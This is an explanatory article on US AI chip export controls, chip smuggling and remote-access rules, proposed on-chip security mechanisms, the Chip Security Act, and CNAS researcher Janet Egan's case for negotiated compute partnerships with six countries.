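# CNAS researchers on AI chip exports: the diffusion rule, the Gulf deals and secure chips

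## What chip export controls cover and how chips get past them

An AI chip is a specialised processor, such as the graphics processing units that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres. AI companies use thousands of these chips to train and run their models, and the computing power the chips provide is known as compute. Since 2022 the United States has restricted foreign sales of its most advanced AI chips, above all to China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argue that the United States should keep restricting sales to China but export chips to partner countries under security conditions, some of which the chips themselves could enforce.

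Two CNAS reports set out most of the argument. *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published in January 2024, describes security features in a chip that could prove facts about it or limit its use. In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan considers which countries should get how much compute and on what terms. Erich Grunewald has worked with Fist on chip smuggling. Paul Scharre projected how much compute future frontier models will need in a CNAS report published in March 2024.

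CNAS takes no institutional positions, so these views are the authors' own. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded Egan's report. CNAS says it alone controls what it publishes, does no lobbying, and names all its donors on its website each year. It promises to do only scholarly and research work with money from outside the United States. Egan came to CNAS from the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Australia is one of the six countries she wants Washington to court.

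### Why chips, and how a licence works

To slow a rival's AI, Egan would restrict its access to chips rather than target its algorithms or engineers, because chips are easier to control. They are physical objects with a narrow, specialised supply chain, so a government can track and restrict where they go. Know-how is harder to contain. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well.

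R1 also raises an obvious objection to the controls, because DeepSeek built it with fewer chips than its Western competitors used. Egan answers that following takes less compute than leading. By the estimate she cites, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, so a model that takes a thousand units of compute today would take about 125 in two years. New frontier models, meanwhile, keep needing more. If that is right, controls can delay China's access to a particular capability but cannot prevent it for good. They can also limit how many copies of a model Chinese firms run and how many experiments they try. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seems to agree that chips are the bottleneck. He has said that money was never the trouble and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

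The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. A company that wants to ship a chip abroad must first work out whether it needs an export licence, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If it needs one, it applies to BIS, which can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. The controls still apply when a chip is resold, so a Singapore firm that resells a controlled Nvidia server to Shanghai needs permission just as Nvidia would.

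BIS already offers licences for certain chip sales to China, under detailed conditions set out in a rule in the Federal Register (2026) for 15 January. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. The recipient must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to find out who is really using the chips, and must prevent unauthorised remote use. The rule also requires testing of every shipment before export.

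The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, three years after the first limits on chipmaking equipment. A rule that took effect on 17 November 2023 extended the licence requirement to any company that is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. BIS was still explaining this requirement to exporters two and a half years later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

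### Smuggling and renting

A company that may not buy AI chips can still get compute by acquiring them illegally or by using somebody else's.

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a forbidden place or owner, usually by smuggling. A seller ships servers to a buyer who needs no licence, and that buyer or a later one sends them on to China. Each sale can look ordinary to the company making it. Fist and Grunewald wrote about the problem for CNAS in October 2023, and in June 2025 CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Customs records don't capture smuggling, so the estimate relies on inference and could be much too high or too low.

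Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

Remote access is the use of chips over the internet by a customer who does not own them and may be in another country. A Chinese AI company can, for example, rent time on a cluster in Malaysia, send its code and data over the network, and get back a trained model without any chip crossing a forbidden border. Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop this, under an interpretation of the law that BIS adopted years before anyone trained a large language model. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud falls outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed the opinion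 in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The difference matters for any proposed remedy. Location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is, might reveal that a server has gone missing from Malaysia, but it would not detect a customer in Hangzhou remotely using a server that is still where it should be.

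### Megaspeed

Both routes come up in the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in sales that required no licence. McGuire (2026) uses *New York Times* reporting to set out the sequence of events in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

In the autumn of 2023 a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, who worked at Megaspeed, handed over ownership of the firm to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days later, in November, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. The transfer came three weeks after the Commerce Department had tightened its rules to stop sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. (McGuire is evidently counting from the announcement of those rules in October, since the requirement took effect on 17 November.)

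Megaspeed had no customers at that point and had never run a data centre. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. Yet the Chinese technology group Alibaba signed up as its anchor customer, and Megaspeed then received billions of dollars in financing, which it spent on AI chips. Sellers shipped the chips without a licence because exports to Singapore didn't need one and Megaspeed was nominally a Singaporean company.

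Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. According to McGuire, one possible source is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. Selling AI chips to Aivres requires no licence because the controls do not cover Chinese firms inside the United States.

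Investigators suspect that Megaspeed sent chips into China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that they also suspect it of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips. Shipping controlled chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout, but renting them to Alibaba from a data centre in Southeast Asia was probably lawful for a company that really was Singaporean. If Megaspeed was a Chinese company behind a Singapore front, however, then from November 2023 onwards sales to it needed a licence, even if every chip stayed where the seller delivered it.

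Accounts of the affair differ on Jensen Huang's title because he resigned on 12 November 2026 and the board reinstated him on 23 November. NVIDIA named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim replacement when he resigned. He was therefore chief executive when he testified. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*, the directors said they were satisfied with his "candor and ability" and, after input from senior levels of the US government, confident that his return posed no national security risk.

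Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He added that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. Both statements are limited to belief, which matters legally but is not decisive. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so declining to look does not protect a seller. Huang also wrote that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and he described changes at Nvidia: a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls, and a technology called Fleet Intelligence, meant to help detect smuggling.

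Under questioning, Huang said that he first became aware of possible smuggling to China around 2025 and that he could not answer for the firms to which his customers resold. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but the hearings did not establish the number, which McGuire considers the most important thing they could have revealed. No one has yet proved who ultimately controlled Megaspeed or whether Nvidia knew more than Huang says. McGuire sees at least a "massive compliance failure" and leaves it to the investigators to determine what Nvidia knew. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

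Even if the most innocent account is true, a firm with $5.7 million in the bank went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of a strategic technology. None of the sales required a licence, so no official had to review them beforehand.

### The rule of November 2026

During the scandal, the government changed the law on both routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency collects comments. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed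 its release to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

The rule controls remote access by regulating the sale of the chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre anywhere abroad that will supply a "significant volume" of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will decide applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to apply for and obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, on the ground that they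 do not pose the same threat.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a frontier training run uses.

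Chips in separate data centres count together if the sites are networked to work as one. A Chinese company might still stay under the threshold by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the threshold and on how chips are added up. The firm also calls "contestable" some of BIS's claims in the rule about whether earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote customers were legal, an argument that presumably interests Megaspeed's lawyers.

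The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting colleagues. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in all five countries if the exporter reports the transactions, so an American cloud firm can keep building in Malaysia while a local competitor has to wait for a licence. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences ranging from import restrictions to a lower standing in the export control system. The same document formally repeals the diffusion rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system of country tiers, which was never enforced.

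If the five-country requirement had existed in 2023, Megaspeed's suppliers would have had to apply for licences regardless of who owned the company, and BIS could at least have asked how a firm with no customers planned to pay. The Aivres gap is still open because a sale inside the United States is not an export. The remote-access control depends on what companies find out about each other. Exporters and data centres must now carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking for indirect Chinese ownership. In his written statement to the Senate, Huang says Nvidia has a global team that does this kind of work, but he concedes that a company cannot stop smuggling by itself.

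## Chips that can prove where they are and refuse to run

The November 2026 rule leaves exporters and data-centre owners to find out who is really behind an order. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed using security features on the chip to do part of this work. They call these features on-chip mechanisms, though later writers often call them hardware-enabled mechanisms.

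The case begins with the drawbacks of ordinary export controls. To be effective, controls have to be far-reaching, which reduces American chip firms' sales, alienates partner countries and gives foreign manufacturers a reason to drop American suppliers. Controls are also hard to enforce. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a CNAS working paper published eleven months later, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri (2024) note that a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. They cite a smuggler who created a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

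BIS cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the United States, so it controls whole classes of chips and restricts many harmless users. The problem grows as algorithms improve, because weaker chips become good enough for a given dangerous capability and BIS then has to control those too.

Aarne, Fist and Withers think chips could do better because they already contain most of the necessary parts. Apple's iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and some firms sell hardware with features they can switch off remotely. The premise is true, but it supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because commercial security features mostly protect a chip's owner from outsiders, whereas export enforcement needs a chip that is secure against its owner. Nvidia has said that the security features of its H100 generation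 are not meant to withstand "sophisticated physical attacks".

### The security module and the operating licence

The proposed design puts a hardened security module, a small dedicated processor, on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs its hardware, is genuine and up to date, and that any operating licence the chip needs is current. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from working.

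The firmware check matters as much as the licence. Somebody will eventually find a flaw in the firmware, and without the check, an owner who wanted to exploit it could decline to install the fix. Under this design, the chip would stop working until the owner installed the fix.

Trustworthy firmware can then enforce limits on how the owner uses the chip and carry out remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and the software it is running. Attestation is the basis for what the authors call verification, in which a chip's user makes a claim that an outsider can check. For example, an AI company might show how much computation or which dataset it used in a training run. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off region of the processor, prevents the user from faking the result and keeps the underlying code and data private.

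Verification only provides information. The chip keeps working even if the user makes a false claim or refuses to make one. Enforcement comes from the operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically for the chip to keep running. This is separate from the export licence, which covers only the shipment. If BIS discovered that a buyer had used a front company, the manufacturer could withhold the next key.

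Fist, Burga and Chilukuri describe licences that expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set time. They also describe a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A buyer could still use chips limited this way for most purposes, but could not combine thousands of them to train a frontier model.

### How a reply time becomes a distance

Location verification is a narrower tool, and the 2024 working paper treats it as the one governments could adopt first. A trusted "landmark" server sends a signal to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange.

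Suppose a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal could cover at most 1,500 kilometres in that time. That includes the trip to the chip and back, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres from the server. The real distance is almost certainly shorter, because signals move more slowly in fibre-optic cable and the chip takes time to respond. A smuggler can delay the reply, which only makes the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

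The nearest corner of China is about 2,400 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a chip in China would need at least 16 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi. A reply within 5 milliseconds rules out China. It does not rule out Iran, which is also under a US arms embargo and lies across the Gulf, well inside the 750-kilometre circle. To tell neighbouring countries apart, the operator would need shorter time limits or more servers in well-chosen places. The check's imprecision benefits honest customers, because the check does not reveal a data centre's address or what the chips are doing.

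If the server does all the timing, the chip only has to sign its reply. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri also consider letting the chip measure the delay itself and slow down automatically if it cannot show that it is outside a restricted region. That would need much stronger hardware security. Both versions are reliable only if the signing key stays secret, so the key must never leave the chip.

A chip in Abu Dhabi would still pass a location check if its owner rented it to a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy it, because its replies would still arrive on time. Remote attestation would identify the chip and its software but not the customer paying to use them. A meter might reveal an unusually large training run, and a cap on cluster size would restrict any customer. The government could use an operating licence to end the arrangement, but only after somebody had discovered it, and it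 would still depend mostly on know-your-customer checks for that.

### How secure is secure enough

The protection a chip needs depends on who has it. *Secure, Governable Chips* describes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. An "adversary" is anyone trying to get round the mechanism, including an otherwise ordinary company. A large American cloud provider might be minimally adversarial, since it has little reason to attack its own chips. A data-centre operator who would cheat if they could avoid being caught, but who wants to go on buying chips next year, is covertly adversarial. A Chinese buyer of smuggled chips has nothing to hide from the manufacturer and can attack the chips openly.

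Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore accept tamper-evident hardware for some uses. An attacker may be able to break into it, but the attack leaves a permanent mark, which is enough to deter covert cheating if inspectors occasionally check the chips. Tamper evidence doesn't help with a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre that no American inspector will ever visit. That chip has to be tamper-proof, meaning that it defeats the attack itself.

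The rollout follows the same order. Manufacturers would begin with firmware updates that put an early form of operating licence on chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, and later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing. Governments would also need a register of who owns the chips. The authors estimated that leading firms could close the technical gaps, chiefly in hardware security, in 18 months to four years. Firms that started in January 2024 would therefore have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028. Chips sold before then would lack the new hardware, which software updates cannot add.

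Chip firms have no obvious reason to spend years on a feature that restricts their customers. To give them one, the report proposes "advance export market commitments", modeled on governments' promises to buy a vaccine if somebody develops it. The Commerce Department would promise a firm access to export markets in return for building a specified set of security features. The department might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or to relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. The promise would cost the Treasury nothing and could be worth a great deal to Nvidia. But it works only while the market is otherwise closed. BIS now licenses some chip sales to China on other conditions, and a firm that can get such a license has less reason to redesign its chips.

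The 2024 report proposed export licences whose availability depended on the destination and the security of the chip, not free sale to anyone who accepted a secure chip. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri made this concrete by proposing that BIS presume approval for chips going to the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam if they had secure location verification, and presume denial if they did not. Egan later tied such features to larger exports to partner countries.

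### Back doors, tampering and cost

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri cite the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data, as an example of what not to build. Their designs need no secret monitoring. They say their licensing scheme doesn't imply a power to shut chips down at will, which they don't advocate, and that issuing a licence could require the agreement of several parties, including companies and governments.

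This deals with surveillance better than with dependence. A foreign government whose hospitals run on these chips will notice that they stop working if the keys stop coming, even if nobody can switch them off immediately. Longer licences would reassure it, but they would also give a smuggler longer to use a stolen chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, warns that badly calibrated rules could erode the trust on which American dominance in chips depends. This is a serious objection to operating licences, but a weaker one to a distance check, which cannot stop a chip from working.

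CSIS also objects that the draft Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject, left open what would happen if an attacker compromised a chip's trusted execution environment or falsified its signals. The working paper replies that protection need not be perfect, because a protective enclosure can deter an attacker if breaking it is expensive or likely to destroy the chip. That argument is weaker if an attacker can find a method once and repeat it on thousands of chips.

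Researchers have since proposed sturdier designs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the chip, each checking separately for permission to run, because a sophisticated attacker might defeat firmware-based licensing at a single point. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a dedicated processor that could make verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behaviour, mainly with international agreements in mind. Both designs are for future hardware, so they do not answer the objection for chips now on sale.

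Cost estimates are low but incomplete. Researchers cited in the working paper thought a software-only location check would cost less than $1 million to implement. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, estimated that the act would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra staff at BIS. CBO also expects the private-sector mandate to cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year, but that mandate covers only requests for information. CBO does not count new conditions on an export licence as a mandate, because nobody has a right to the licence. None of these figures includes the cost of redesigning a chip or losing a sale to a foreign rival.

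### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, used those words about the bill's tracking requirements in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The group also says that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. It objects to trade associations' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it.

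The supporters have the stronger case on feasibility. Timing a signal is ordinary engineering, and chips already send their operators data on temperature and power use. But a prototype on a cooperative owner's chip does not show how the check performs against an owner who cheats, so "untested" is a fair description. It applies even more to operating licences on tamper-proof hardware. Aarne, Fist and Withers made a similar point in 2024, when they recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security of existing chips before anyone relied on it.

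### The Chip Security Act

The bill began with a bargain similar to the one CNAS researchers propose. According to the findings in the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), better detection of smuggling could allow partners to receive "streamlined and larger shipments". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to *Chip Security Act* (The Lobby News).

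Under the committee's text, the Commerce Secretary would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably verify whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Companies would have to tell BIS if a mechanism failed to confirm this or if there was evidence of tampering. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares these terms with the original bill of May 2025, which allowed 180 days. The Secretary would also study stronger mechanisms, with a deadline of two years instead of the original one. The Secretary "may" then require them within another two years, where the original bill said "shall", so a stronger mechanism might arrive four years after enactment.

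Despite its name, a chip security mechanism can be outside the chip. The definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site, and the Secretary decides which option applies. If the Secretary chose audits, a company could comply by sending someone to count servers, without any signal, security module or operating licence. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that an owner with notice of a visit can rearrange things beforehand. The Malaysian smuggler did roughly that with his 2,400 chips.

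In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered an amendment to the annual defence bill that is more explicit about what the law would not require. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. An American company could also comply by certifying that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, which would suit a US cloud provider in the Gulf. The Secretary could vary the mechanism by region and company, much as the 2024 report proposed, and could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. The March text made a reporting requirement compulsory, but under the amendment the final rule only "may include" it.

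Huizenga's version also includes remote access in the Secretary's initial study but not in the binding requirement. For the study, the Secretary must look for ways to detect chips that someone has "illegally diverted or accessed". The requirement mentions only diversion, so the rented chip in Abu Dhabi would pass.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The present bill does not include the second requirement, in effect an operating licence.

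Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in an interview published on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately conceded that it could implement the bill's tracking measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but adding that "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Foster has a stake in the matter, and no document supports his account. Still, it fits Nvidia's own remark about technical feasibility, and the company already sells related software, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

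By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to put the Act into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control measures. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects are good. On 4 December the final text was not yet out, so it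 was still unclear whether companies must report a failed check or the Secretary may leave that duty out.

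## Country tiers or negotiated partnerships: Egan's argument

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to decide who could buy AI chips, and how many, for every country at once through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. Egan thinks the rule had the right goals but the wrong method. She would instead have Washington negotiate agreements with a few countries that it particularly needs.

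### How the diffusion rule worked

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, were exempt from this requirement, and about 120 countries faced caps. Adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips at all.

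The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, gives the figures for the middle tier in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A company there could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. 50,000 H100s would fill one large data centre and draw about 70 megawatts, including servers and cooling. For comparison, the American company xAI trained its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, on 200,000 Nvidia chips.

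A data-centre company could exceed the caps if it met strict security standards and reported on its operations. Large cloud providers that gained trusted status could put up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to 25 per cent across the whole tier. American providers also had to keep more than half of theirs in the United States. For example, an American company with a million chips could have installed up to 250,000 across the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in India, provided that more than 500,000 stayed in the United States. Even a trusted company could not build the largest data centres in much of the world, though the size limit rose every year.

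The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without needing the chips that trained it. Companies could export the weights of the most advanced closed models only to firms with headquarters in the allied tier, under strict cybersecurity standards. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the aim as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Six months after the rule, xAI used more than six times that much for Grok 4, by the estimate Egan cites.

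Companies in the United States and abroad also had to prevent Chinese customers from training frontier models through the cloud. Egan describes this as closing "a well-known loophole".

The allies left out of the top tier were angry. Poland's deputy prime minister called the rule "incomprehensible", Israel convened an emergency panel, and India signalled that it would object. The European Commission said that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Oracle, an American cloud company that stood to lose a lot under the rule, suggested renaming it the "Export Control Framework for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC".

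In May, before the compliance date, the Trump administration abandoned the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal repeal came only with the remote-access rule of November 2026. Until then, most middle-tier countries could keep buying chips without a licence. The main exceptions were states in the Middle East and Central Asia, which BIS had placed under controls in 2023.

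### Does selling compute buy influence?

Egan starts from the claim that the country with the most compute will lead in AI. The compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five and a half months, or roughly 20-fold in two years. By then a follower may need only 125 units of compute to match a model that takes 1,000 today, but the leader will be using about 20,000. The leader can also use its models to improve the next ones, so Egan expects a lead in compute to reinforce itself. She acknowledges that returns to scale might flatten, or that somebody might find an architecture that needs far fewer chips.

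She then argues that the United States must supply other countries as well as outbuild them. She cites the dollar as a precedent. In 2012 Washington used its influence over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments, to have Iranian banks disconnected, and Iran entered negotiations. She also warns of a repeat of Huawei, the Chinese company that sold 5G equipment to much of the world before Western governments noticed the risk. BT, the British telecoms firm, puts the cost of removing Huawei's equipment at about $646 million over five years. Egan says AI models are fairly easy to swap but data centres are not, so the first supplier could keep its customers for decades.

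The comparison with SWIFT overstates the leverage. A bank needs the payments network every day, but a chip that Brazil has already bought keeps working regardless of the country's relations with Washington, unless it requires something like an operating licence. The claim of "decades" is also doubtful. The building and its power supply may last that long, but a month later, in an article about China, Egan put the chips' life at three to four years. A customer can reconsider at each replacement if another supplier has chips to sell.

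In *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), Egan argues that American chips are unlikely to tie Chinese developers to American technology in the long run. This is consistent with expecting chip sales to create dependence in Brazil, since China has a chip industry and a government determined to use it, while Brazil has no AI chip industry and no prospect of one soon. But then the dependence comes mostly from the lack of a rival supplier, and Egan expects China to export frontier compute aggressively once it can.

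### Did the limits drive partners away?

Egan then argues that broad, unilateral controls make partners look for other suppliers. She points to Dutch parliamentary motions for a national cloud and to an EU plan to raise about $230 billion for AI computing. Losing these governments' goodwill could also weaken American controls on China, which depend on cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea. Those countries make equipment, materials and components essential to producing advanced chips.

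Governments have kept seeking independence since the diffusion rule was rescinded, although their efforts should have slowed if the rule was driving them. Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon of CNAS maintain a Sovereign AI Index, which tracks government-backed projects to build up a country's own computing, models or data. In *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), they count 51 new projects in the second half of 2025, the most in any half-year, and 41 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. Those two periods, both after the rescission, account for half of the 184 projects that governments have started since 2023.

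Governments may have planned some of the 2025 projects while the rule was still pending, and nobody knows how many they would have launched if it had survived, but demand did not fall. According to a Lawfare article of February 2026, many countries are hedging against the possibility that Washington will change the rules, restrict access or exploit their dependence, while it is also fighting its allies over tariffs. Repealing the rule four months after announcing it was unlikely to ease that fear. Egan foresaw part of the problem, warning that tariffs, which she left out of her analysis, might make her proposals insufficient.

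There is less evidence that partners are leaving American suppliers. In the index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and about half of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April 2026, though an undisclosed partner may be American too. Chinese models, largely absent before 2025, now appear in projects in six countries. For now, governments mostly pursue independence from the United States with American chips, which supports Egan's case that Washington has time to make a better offer.

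Chavez, Chilukuri and Scanlon think Washington should make access to American technology more predictable and stop hoping that partners will adopt it wholesale. That advice is hard to reconcile with individually negotiated deals. A government can plan around a published quota, even one it dislikes, but it has to renegotiate a bilateral agreement whenever either side changes its mind.

### Six countries

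Egan would keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and its closest allies, and supply "subfrontier" compute to other countries on terms that suit each. She would first approach three kinds of country. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are undemocratic states with the money and energy to rival American computing capacity. India and Brazil are emerging economies with large AI ambitions that China might bring under its influence. Australia and the United Kingdom are allies she trusts with frontier development, through the AUKUS defence partnership.

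Egan turns to allies because the United States is short of power. New data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. Australia has land, sunshine and a precedent in Pine Gap, a secret outback base it runs jointly with the United States under a 1966 treaty. Electricity is expensive in Britain, so its main contribution would be researchers and its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Both countries were in the diffusion rule's top tier, so neither needed relief from it.

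The rule would have affected India more. The government's AI programme planned to buy 10,000 chips, well within the cap, but the conglomerate Reliance was reportedly planning a three-gigawatt data centre. Egan likes India's caution about Chinese technology, including its bans on more than 200 Chinese apps, but notes that smugglers have moved AI chips through India to Russia. She suggests that the United States and India jointly design an agreement that includes AI applications in public services and drug development.

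Brazil has more than half of Latin America's data-centre capacity and let Huawei into its 5G networks despite American pressure. Egan would attach controls to large chip exports to Brazil, including measures to stop China from remotely using frontier levels of compute, and would offer help with agricultural AI in return.

Egan never says how much compute counts as frontier, and her examples make the threshold hard to infer. Brazil's Scala AI City is due to start at 54 megawatts and grow to 4.75 gigawatts, and the campus planned in Abu Dhabi is five gigawatts. She cites an estimate that training a leading model will take five gigawatts by 2030. If developers complete both sites and the estimate is right, Brazil and the UAE, which she wants to keep below the frontier, will each have a site about large enough to train such a model. Washington would then have to rely on restricting who controls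 the chips and what they may do with them.

Egan would roughly keep the diffusion rule's conditions but negotiate the quantities of chips. For the Emirates, she recommends the rule's security requirements as a baseline. She wants strong physical and cyber security, know-your-customer checks on cloud users, and technical and other measures against diversion. She would let compute spread elsewhere only with suitable safeguards.

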